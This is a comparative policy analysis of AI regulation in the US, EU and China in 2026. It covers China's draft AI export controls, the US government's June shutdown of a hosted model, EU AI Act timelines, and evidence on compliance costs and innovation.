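The first condition, the computing threshold, is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. It may catch few Chinese models, because their developers have less computing power than American developers. The second condition, on size, catches more. A mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters might use only 50 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under 5% of the draft's computing threshold, but the draft would still restrict it because of its size. Chan (2026), in *China moves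 to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above 2 trillion parameters. Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The third condition is the hardest to plan around, because a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases a new one.

The thresholds for agents look low. One restricts the technology for planning a chain of at least 20 subtasks if the agent splits up the job with 80% accuracy and completes 90% of the subtasks. An agent that just meets the 90% requirement has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finishing all 20, assuming each subtask succeeds or fails independently and the agent can't retry. Many agents on sale in late 2026 can probably do better. Two other thresholds, each with its own accuracy requirements, cover systems in which 60 or more agents work together and agents that can use at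 least 200 outside tools.

### What a company could still do abroad

The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained without sensitive data. Its options would be as follows:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers through an API, website or app | Not an export |
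| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Not an export |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence; outside the controls once public |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export; needs an ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Export; needs an ordinary licence |

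Automatic licences are meant to be issued practically on request. They would also cover joint research abroad and having chips made in foreign factories. The ministry promises further help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China sponsors.

China's draft controls the transfer of the technology underlying hosted models but expressly leaves foreigners' use of those models unrestricted. The US Commerce Department treated Anthropic's hosted models in the opposite way in June. Anthropic's defenders wanted American courts to interpret "export" as the Chinese draft does.

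The draft is odd as a security measure, though, because it makes selling a model to one foreign company much harder than releasing it to the whole world. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, ranks among the top ten, according to Rong, but is exempt from the controls because DeepSeek has already published its weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so this exemption doesn't cover it, even though a hostile intelligence service would have to steal it and could simply download DeepSeek's model. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy. Hogue-Spears calls open weights China's most successful way of distributing its AI around the world, and requiring a strict licence for them would have damaged that distribution.

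Even an automatic licence would require developers to apply to officials before publishing weights, which they don't have to do now. The ban on malicious-code technology could prevent a developer from lawfully publishing weights at all, if officials applied it to a general-purpose model that is very good at writing attack code. It isn't clear that they intend this, since the ban may be aimed only at specialised tools.

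### What is already in force

The controls are still a draft, but the two ministries attached a registration duty that took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue appears, companies must register before exporting any listed technology or completing an export that had already begun. They have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and then report the buyer, destination, intended use and expected price.

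The duty to register applies to sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad, and cases where its Chinese owner comes under foreign control. The ministry would now learn of a sale like that of Manus in advance, if the company was still in China. The ministry can also demand registration in any other case "by notice or other means". This power resembles the US Commerce Department's "is informed" letters, because officials could extend the duty to one company without publishing a rule.

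On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as an approval, although the announcement of 16 October requires only information and gives no grounds for refusal. The first delayed registration should show whether the commerce ministry's system will work as a permit in practice, as the CAC's does for chatbots.

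Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. For the catalogue's last revision, the ministry published a draft on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) and the final version on 15 July (CGTN, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, 2025). If this revision takes about as long, the AI controls would become final in late April 2027. Officials could move faster now that AI has the leadership's attention, or more slowly if the controls become part of the AI safety talks between China and the United States that Chan reports. The ministry says that the revision isn't aimed at any country.

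### Central command or bargaining

The events of 2026 can be read as parts of a single plan. Within seven months, the government blocked the sale of Manus, tightened the rules on outbound investment and drafted export controls, while Xi called for human control over AI. According to the October announcement, the ministries acted "with approval". It doesn't name the approver, which in Chinese official usage points to someone more senior. Two leading developers had registered within six days. Hogue-Spears sees a pattern in which China speeds up its AI inside a controlled perimeter and then limits how it reaches everyone else.

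Other facts fit bargaining better. Manus left China unhindered, only a few months after Beijing's city government had publicised the registration of another AI assistant from the same founders. Local governments compete for technology companies and have little reason to look for problems in the ones they attract. The summer talks began with options as severe as keeping the best models in China, but the resulting draft exempts hosted services and places almost no restrictions on open weights, the two channels through which Chinese developers reach most of their foreign users. The companies took part in those talks, and they also have regular contact with officials elsewhere. For example, the industry ministry's research academy and the body that manages China's internet addresses contributed to the World Internet Conference report alongside Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax.

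Cheap access to Chinese models gives China influence abroad, so a planner could have chosen the same exemptions without any lobbying. The mild draft is therefore weaker evidence of bargaining than it first appears. The history of Manus is stronger evidence, because a leadership with a settled plan to keep AI agents in China would probably not have let one of the most famous leave and then spent most of a year getting it back.

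The most likely account combines the two readings. The Party leadership decides what matters and can overrule any ministry or company, as it probably did with Manus. It intervenes rarely and often late. The rest of the time, the ministries write the rules, and companies that the leadership wants to succeed can often persuade them to leave room for business.

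## Speed and predictability compared

In June 2026, less than a day after the first warning about Claude Fable 5, American officials issued an order that forced it offline. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't fine a model developer under it until August 2026. The American figure measures how long a government took to act on a danger, while the European one measures how long it took to make a rule and start enforcing it, so comparing them doesn't show which system is faster. Developers usually care more about how long they must wait to release a finished model. By that measure the EU is the fastest of the three, because the AI Act sets no waiting period.

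### Dated cases

| Kind of speed | Case | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a rule | US: Mythos announcement to executive order | 7 April – 2 June 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Making a rule | US: order to finished (unpublished) framework | 2 June – 1 August 2026 | 60 days |
| Making a rule | EU: proposal of the AI Act to power to fine model developers | April 2021 – 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
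| Making a rule | China: draft measures on generative AI to their taking effect | April – 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| Acting on a danger | US: Amazon's warning to the Commerce Department's letter | 11–12 June 2026 | Under 24 hours |
| Acting on a danger | US: letter to shutdown of Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | Under 5 hours |
| Acting on a danger | EU: new powers to first formal requests | 2–24 August 2026 | 22 days |
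| Acting on a danger | EU: Hugging Face disclosure to reported demand for information | July – 9 October 2026 | Over 2 months |
| Acting on a danger | China: news of the Manus sale to the order against it | December 2025 – April 2026 | About 4 months |
| Waiting to release | US: Fable 5 offline | 12 June – 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
| Waiting to release | US: GPT-5.6 preview to public release | 26 June – 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
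| Waiting to release | EU: waiting period under the AI Act | – | None |
| Waiting to release | China: new rules to public opening of Baidu's Ernie Bot | 15–31 August 2023 | 16 days |
| Waiting to release | China: unveiling to public opening of Ernie Bot | 16 March – 31 August 2023 | 5½ months |

The US government wrote its order quickly but was still changing it shortly before Trump signed it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note to clients, dates the cancelled signing to 21 May, so the review period fell from 90 days to 30 in the final 12 days.

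The 90-minute deadline that Anthropic reportedly faced in June seems to come from a phone call, not from the Commerce Department's letter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said that in hours of talks earlier that day, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

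Officials imposed the controls in one day, which left little time to check the warning. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Officials then took 18 days to lift the controls.

The Commission took 22 days to begin using its powers, but that doesn't show how quickly it can deal with a danger. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that the August requests were only a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Hugging Face break-in is a better test. OpenAI disclosed it in July, and the Commission still hadn't opened formal proceedings in early December. The AI Office was less inactive than these dates suggest, since it was in informal contact with the company throughout, but a danger that spread within days would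 have needed a much quicker response. Staffing is probably part of the problem. Lawfare cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, while the Office's evaluation unit had 36 in August.

In China's case, the measured delay depends on the starting date. Hogue-Spears points out that Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, 16 days after the generative AI measures took effect, and argues that published requirements speed up release for companies that have prepared. But Baidu had unveiled the chatbot in March 2023, five and a half months before opening it, and had kept most of the public on a waiting list. Baidu may have needed part of that time to improve the product, so regulation probably delayed the release by somewhere between 16 days and five and a half months.

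By April 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered in China, an average of about 18 a month since Ernie Bot opened. The total includes only services that succeeded, and it doesn't measure how long each one waited or how many developers gave up. The separate rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to complete a filing once the papers are in order, but the generative AI measures set no time limit for the security assessment, which is the harder step.

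### The same model under each regime

Suppose a developer has used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws about as well as Mythos does. The developer wants to release it to the public as a hosted chatbot on 1 March 2027. To keep the comparison simple, assume the developer is based in the jurisdiction where it launches.

| | United States | European Union | China |
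|---|---|---|---|
| What it can know beforehand | Officials may want up to 30 days' access; the score that triggers designation is classified | The model is above the 10²⁵ threshold; the duties and their deadlines are public | The 31 content risks, sample sizes and pass marks are public; the officials' own questions are not |
| Whom it must ask | Nobody by law; in practice, the NSA and the White House | Nobody, but it must notify the Commission | The provincial office of the CAC, then the CAC in Beijing |
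| What could still stop the release | A request to delay, or an export-control letter | Its own finding that the risk is unacceptable, or an order from the Commission | A failed test, or an answer that officials dislike |

In the United States, the developer should expect the administration to contact it before launch, because an administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration first. If the developer gives officials the full 30 days and the partner stage lasts 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, it has to hand over the model on 17 January, 43 days before a 1 March launch. No published rule limits the length of the partner stage, so the developer can't promise customers the launch date.

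It can't rely on the government's approval either. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. A source quoted by Axios made the weaker claim that officials knew the launch date and didn't object. Officials still ordered restrictions three days after the launch. They say Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The charge is hard to assess because the order was ten days old and officials had another seven weeks to write the procedures it called for.

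In the EU, most of the dates are known far in advance. If the developer settles its training plan on 1 September 2026, it must notify the Commission by 15 September through a secure online system called EU SEND. If it follows the code of practice, it also needs a safety framework by 13 October and a model report by launch day, or by 22 March if it supplies an interim version first. It can launch the chatbot on 1 March even if the AI Office has not finished reading the company's documents.

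The developer's own assessment is the most likely obstacle to release. A model this good at hacking would probably reach one of the higher tiers for cyberattacks, and the developer would have to delay or restrict it until the safeguards were adequate. If the Commission objected after the launch, the developer would normally have some warning, because the AI Office can start a structured dialogue before it formally requests information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. However, a dangerous model would remain available during this process.

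In China, the developer can run all the published tests in-house and find out whether the model passes. Those tests would give very little weight to its hacking skill. But the company can't know when its filing number will arrive. The national legislature also holds its annual session in early March, when officials may be more cautious than usual about a new chatbot that will answer questions on politics.

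A European developer can therefore plan the date with some confidence, and a Chinese developer can plan most of the content. An American developer whose model is near the level of Mythos can plan neither with much certainty. Below that level, an American developer has the easiest path of the three, because no federal rule requires it to notify anyone or ask permission.

### Rules and standards

The legal distinction between rules and standards helps explain such differences. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide before anyone drives. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards whether a particular driver went too fast.

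Rules cost more to make, because lawmakers have to study the roads and settle on a number. Standards cost more to use, because every driver has to guess what a judge will think and every judge has to work out the answer. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often people use the law. In simplified form, a rule is the better choice when:

number of cases > (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) ÷ (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)

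Suppose a detailed rule on AI releases takes 20,000 hours to write and a vague standard takes 2,000. Companies and officials then spend 100 hours on each release under the rule and 1,000 under the standard. The rule takes 18,000 more hours to write but saves 900 hours per release, so the total time is equal after 20 releases. If the technology changes so much that officials must rewrite the rule every two years, the rule saves time only if there are more than 20 releases in each two-year period.

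On this reasoning, China was right to write detailed tests for chatbots. Developers registered hundreds of services in under two years, and deciding each case from first principles would have taken officials a great deal of work. As the theory predicts, the tests have also become outdated, because they leave out hacking and other dangerous abilities. Chinese law also contains standards. Officials decide case by case whether a service can "mobilise" society, and they put their own questions to every model.

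The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a pure rule. Anyone can apply it with a short calculation, but it became less accurate as developers learned to train good models with less computation. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is a standard, and the code of practice turns part of it into rules by setting deadlines and naming four risks. The developer, and then perhaps the Commission, must still judge whether a risk is acceptable.

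The theory also gives some support to the American approach, because it makes sense to decide cases one at a time when they are few and unlike each other. Very few models came near Mythos in ability in 2026, and their abilities changed within months, so a detailed rule might have been out of date before anyone used it twice.

A legal standard normally becomes clearer with use, as courts publish decisions and later parties learn roughly what a word like "unreasonable" means. The American decisions of 2026 mostly don't provide this guidance. The Commerce Department sent its letters privately, the framework is secret and no court ruled on the June order. The next developer can see that Anthropic and OpenAI had to wait, but not what evidence would have let them avoid the delay. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which companies may have to navigate personalities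 as much as policy.

The NSA's classified benchmark has an even worse combination of drawbacks. Officials have to do the research needed to set a threshold in advance, as they would for a rule. But developers can't read it, so they lose the main advantage of a threshold and still have to guess, as they would under a standard.

### How the EU moved its own deadline

A published rule may not take effect on schedule. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They depend on technical standards that explain in detail how to comply. The European Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, citing late standards and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that check products. It warned that going ahead before these were in place could greatly increase the cost of compliance.

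The Commission first wanted the rules to start when standards were available, so companies would have had to prepare for a date that depended on how quickly the standards were finished. The final law instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These are 16 months and a year later, respectively, than the original dates.

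Member states gave their final approval on 29 June, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, which the law firm Garrigues called "the very last minute". It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Until then, a careful company had to prepare for rules that would probably not apply. A company that hired lawyers and tested its software in 2025 spent the money early, while a competitor that bet on a delay saved it. This experience will influence how some companies respond to the EU's next deadline.

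In Kaplow's terms, the EU had promised the precision of a rule before it had finished the work of writing one. The Act fixed the date in 2024, but the committees drafting the technical standards still had to supply much of the content.

The postponement was still much less disruptive than the American intervention in June. Companies could follow the proposal through the legislature for eight months, and nobody lost a working product overnight. It also left the duties on frontier models unchanged. Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over those models, and those powers began on 2 August. The episode is good evidence that a statute can be unpredictable, but a developer of frontier models would have been right to trust the date in the Act.

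A smaller change did affect makers of chatbots and image generators. Those with products on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. Anyone launching on 3 August had to comply at once. This gave developers a reason to launch before 2 August, even if their products were not ready.

### Whether unpublished criteria favour large developers

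Stan calls the secrecy of the White House's framework an advantage for incumbents because mostly large companies have read it. Fixed costs support this view. A company of any size needs roughly the same number of lawyers, Washington staff and people with security clearances to learn what an unpublished rule means. If they cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

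Uncertainty about launch dates doesn't affect most small developers, because their models are far below the threshold. It would hurt a medium-sized company that is catching up with the leaders. Its investors will want to know when it can launch, and it can't tell them whether the NSA will designate its model or how long the partner stage will last. No such company is publicly known to have lost a launch this way, so for now the harm is a reasonable inference.

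The two developers that visibly lost time in June were among the largest. Anthropic had repeatedly told the government that Fable 5 was coming, but this didn't help. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about the company's "lack of seriousness" and called it overconfident. Unpublished criteria may therefore favour companies that get on well with the administration more than big companies. In some ways this is worse than favouring size, because even a company that grows can't be sure of staying in favour.

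Customers face similar uncertainty. For 13 days only a small group of organisations could use GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complained that this kept its best tools from developers and cyber defenders. A small security firm outside the group had to compete with others that might be inside it. Foreign customers had even less certainty. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days.

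Published rules can also favour large companies. A Chinese start-up needs 10,000 keywords and thousands of test questions, just as Alibaba does, and the EU's safety chapter requires work that only a well-funded developer can do properly. But a start-up can read those requirements, estimate the cost and decide whether to go ahead. China doesn't have 346 large AI developers, so many smaller companies must have met its requirements.

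### The case for flexibility

The government's best argument for judging models case by case is that in March 2026 it didn't know what it would need to control in April. A threshold written before Mythos would have been based on older models and would probably have been set in the wrong place. Officials who judge each model as it appears can raise or lower the bar as attackers' tools and defenders' systems improve. The official who told Axios that Mythos-level models must go through the administration also said that other models were no threat, because none had passed the bar Mythos set. If officials keep to this, the rest of the industry can ignore the scheme.

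Flexibility also let officials act within a day, without a review by other agencies, and change their minds within three weeks. If attackers really had been getting the full abilities of Mythos through Fable 5, a week of consultation could have allowed serious harm. Neither the EU's dialogue and formal requests nor China's registration tests are designed for that situation.

Hogue-Spears records that when OpenAI limited its launch, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". If that is true, a voluntary scheme has benefits, because developers can try it out and officials can correct mistakes without waiting for Congress. BGR, whose clients have good reason to dislike delays, accepted the 30-day scheme as "a workable starting point".

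These arguments are strong for emergencies but much weaker for ordinary launches. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the preview of GPT-5.6, so officials were not responding to a sudden discovery. The company's request for a repeatable process was modest. Officials could grant it by publishing their criteria and a time limit, as De Mooy proposes, and still judge whether a model is dangerous.

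Anthropic raised a more fundamental objection in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that if one narrow way round a model's safeguards justified withdrawing it, the same test would halt nearly every new frontier release. No developer can yet make a model that nobody can trick, so officials applying the test consistently would have had to stop every developer. They didn't, so they must have been using a narrower criterion, and publishing it would have limited their freedom to act only slightly.

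China and the EU both let officials use judgement within published procedures. The CAC's officials ask their own questions after the standard tests, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it used less computation than the threshold. The US government could likewise keep its power to act overnight but let each emergency order lapse after two weeks unless officials gave the developer written reasons for extending it. Under that rule, by 26 June either the order covering Anthropic's models would have lapsed or the company would have received written reasons for its extension.

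## Effects on innovation compared

American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a commentary on EU policy, cites these numbers and expects the AI Act to widen the gap. But the Act can't have contributed much to the 2024 gap, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. China doesn't fit the argument either, because its developers came second even though they needed a censor's approval before opening their chatbots to the public, a stricter check than any the AI Act requires before a launch.

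To show that a rule slows innovation, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. The most convincing studies follow the same product in two markets, or compare firms that a rule covers with similar firms outside it, before and after it takes effect. Another test would be whether developers stop training just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as they would tend to do if its duties were a heavy burden. This would be hard to check because developers rarely publish their training totals.

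CERRE defines innovation as invention that spreads and does some good, judged by public policy and fundamental rights. The EU's ban on tools for making non-consensual sexual images reduces the number of products on sale, but few people would call that a loss of innovation.

### Capital and chips

Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Britain is a useful check on the argument about Europe because it has no AI Act. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, but its private AI investment was 24 times as large. A European country can evidently fall far behind in private AI investment without the Act.

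China has about a twelfth of America's private investment, yet its models are only months behind. This is partly because the private investment figure excludes government money and what companies such as Alibaba spend on their own models. Electricity, skilled workers and the size of the home market also differ between the three jurisdictions. A Chinese or American start-up can reach hundreds of millions of people in one language, while the EU has 24 official languages.

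American chip controls make the comparison with China even harder. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800, a chip whose capabilities Nvidia had reduced to comply with the export limits of the time. Some of the gap between Chinese and American models must therefore come from US export rules rather than Chinese regulation. The shortage may also have helped Chinese developers by giving them a strong reason to find cheaper ways to train models.

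Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

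The chip rule is too recent to have slowed any model released by early December, but it will make comparisons unreliable from 2027 onwards. If Chinese releases slow next year, it will be hard to separate the rule's effect from that of China's own export controls.

### What EU rules cost a frontier developer

The best study of European delays is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which tracks 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Based on public sources, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets mainly to regulation.

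The main obstacle was data-protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This is encouraging for the Act, but the data cover only the first ten months of its duties for general-purpose models and end before the Commission could impose fines.

Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the best model. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late while it was the top-ranked model, although European developers could use it through an API immediately. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market.

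Britain and the EU have broadly similar data-protection laws, but GovAI describes EU regulators as more aggressive in enforcing their law and slower to explain how it applied to language models. How officials apply a law may therefore matter as much to a developer as what the law requires.

Studies of models don't capture delays to the products built on them. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Europeans usually wait three to five months for major American technology products, and that regulation is one of several causes and a growing one. Earlier that year, Google had launched AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in only eight of the EU's 27 member states, and one of its executives blamed the regulatory burden. Civil-society groups told Euronews (2025) that European consumers weren't missing out. Neither side is neutral, and a company lobbying for lighter rules has a reason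 to blame regulation for a late launch.

The paperwork itself is cheap for a large developer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the extra cost per model from the salaries of five additional staff, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality-management system:

| Training operations | Investment in the model | Extra compliance cost | Share of total |
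|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.99 billion | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and it estimated the cost of a parliamentary draft, not the final Act or the code of practice. However, it used cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries. Even if the true cost were ten times its estimate, it would be about 4% of the investment in a model at the EU's threshold.

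The estimate leaves out the cost of delay, which could easily be larger. If a developer expected a new model to earn €1 million a day, a one-day delay would cost about as much as the whole compliance bill for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act imposes no waiting period, so a developer bears this cost only if it holds a model back because its safeguards aren't ready or it is unsure what the Commission will accept.

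### What the June shutdown cost

Anthropic is not known to have published a figure for its losses while Fable 5 was offline. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that the company's revenue run rate, meaning its current sales projected over a year, had passed $47 billion just before the shutdown. That gives an upper limit for the 19 days:

$47 billion × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.4 billion

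The real loss must have been far smaller. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Fortune (2026) reported that customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

During the shutdown, FutureSearch re-ran an earlier financial model of Anthropic and published the changes in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The forecast for annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic estimate of its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. That estimate recovered to about $720 billion after the Commerce Department lifted the order.

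These are one forecaster's judgements, not measured losses. But Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast during the shutdown, so the episode evidently didn't deter investors for long.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm" with customers, partners and investors. Its stronger warning, of "material revenue losses", concerns the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the president's order that federal agencies stop using Claude, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. The company may therefore have more to lose from the older dispute.

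Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45% over the previous three months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this mostly to models that compared poorly with competitors' and to problems with how Fable retains customers' data. The shutdown is an unlikely cause because Fable 5 returned on the first day of that quarter. The shutdown could have reduced sales after that only if it had caused a lasting loss of customers' trust.

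Fortune (2026) raised two wider risks in June: OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model, and foreign customers might turn to home-grown alternatives. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public within a month, so any hesitation was brief. Nobody seems to have measured how many foreign customers left, but they had good reason to consider alternatives. GovAI suggests that American national-security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

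### Small firms and open-weight developers

Fixed costs burden small firms most, and the cost estimates in circulation for the AI Act are high. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats figures of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17% in added development costs.

These estimates depend heavily on whether a company already has a quality-management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking its products. Ben Mueller included the cost of setting one up in a study for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that European Commission staff left it out, saying that most companies that make AI systems already have one. Mueller's approach is probably more realistic for a new start-up and the Commission's for an established maker of medical devices.

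The extra 17% applies only to spending on the systems the rules cover. If a company spends a tenth of its AI budget on high-risk systems, the whole budget rises by 1.7%. If it spends half, the budget rises by 8.5%.

These are still forecasts, since the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission has also offered smaller companies simpler documentation, which it expects to save them at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). This implies that the original paperwork would have cost them at least that much. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a more widely quoted saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a broader package of digital rules and isn't an estimate of the AI Act's cost.

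Researchers have had longer to study the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated.

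The GDPR results are the strongest evidence that European digital law can reduce innovation and favour large companies. They apply only partly to the AI Act, because the GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data, while the Act's duties for models with systemic risk cover very few developers. The results are a better guide to how the postponed high-risk rules might affect small software companies.

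In China, the only systematic evidence comes from counts of registrations, which are easy to misread. Chun and colleagues argued in 2024 that registration was slowing innovation, noting that companies had registered only 546 models by March of that year. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that the algorithm registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. The two counts may not use the same categories, but the low number in 2024 clearly did not indicate a lasting limit.

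Small companies can evidently complete registration, since 76% of the organisations in the registry have registered just one algorithm. The five with the most entries, led by Tencent and ByteDance, have 105 between them, less than 2% of the total. However, the registry does not include companies that gave up. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* predicts that large companies will find compliance straightforward and start-ups will struggle, which is plausible even though thousands have complied.

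The count also partly reflects subsidies. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen pays companies up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) per registered algorithm. That payment could exceed the cost of the paperwork, so a start-up there might register an algorithm it would otherwise have kept to itself. No known study compares similar Chinese firms that did and didn't have to register, so the effect of registration on innovation remains unmeasured.

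The success of China's open-weight developers is poor evidence that registration doesn't hinder innovation, because they can publish weights without registering. If anything, it shows how quickly developers release models without such a check. DeepSeek also has a registered service, but registration doesn't seem to have held it back much. DeepSeek first appeared in the registry in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous.

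The White House's framework probably hasn't slowed American open models yet, since it reportedly excludes them. In the EU, a small open-weight developer without a legal department would find it much harder than Alibaba would to meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

### Businesses that only use models

A business that uses someone else's model has few duties under any of the three regimes unless it builds a product for a sensitive purpose or, in China, for the public. Regulation mostly affects such a business indirectly, when models and features arrive late or not at all.

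The App Association (ACT), a trade group for small technology companies, surveyed firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. Six in ten of the European and British firms reported delayed access to frontier models. The group estimates that delayed models and launches cost firms an average of €94,000 to €322,000 each per year. It also found that half of the European and British start-ups actively used AI, compared with nearly two-thirds of the American ones. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* adds, apparently from the same survey, that a third of small European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not.

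The six-in-ten figure and GovAI's 11% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. One late release from a popular developer can affect thousands of firms at once, and a firm may have been thinking of a missing feature rather than a missing model. GovAI's figure is the better measure of how often delays happen. The losses are much less certain because they rest on firms' own estimates of what they would have earned with a product they didn't have, and a group that lobbies for those firms collected the estimates.

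More rigorous evidence comes from China, although it doesn't test regulation directly. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses records of more than 12 million companies founded in China between 2021 and 2024 to compare neighbouring areas of the same city with different levels of AI expertise, measured by patents filed before 2020. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, more new companies appeared in the areas with more expertise. Most of the increase came from small companies that used AI but didn't develop it. China introduced its generative AI rules in the middle of this period, so the rules didn't prevent the increase, but the study can't show whether it would have been larger without them.

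### Whether oversight can help innovation

Supporters of regulation argue that customers adopt a technology sooner if they trust it, and that companies invest more when they know who is liable for harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) supports this argument with examples from other industries. In finance, companies that joined a "sandbox", where they can test new products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15% more money and were 50% more likely to raise capital at all. In environmental policy, the Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed standards prompt companies to find improvements worth more than the cost of complying. A large review of studies found that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity.

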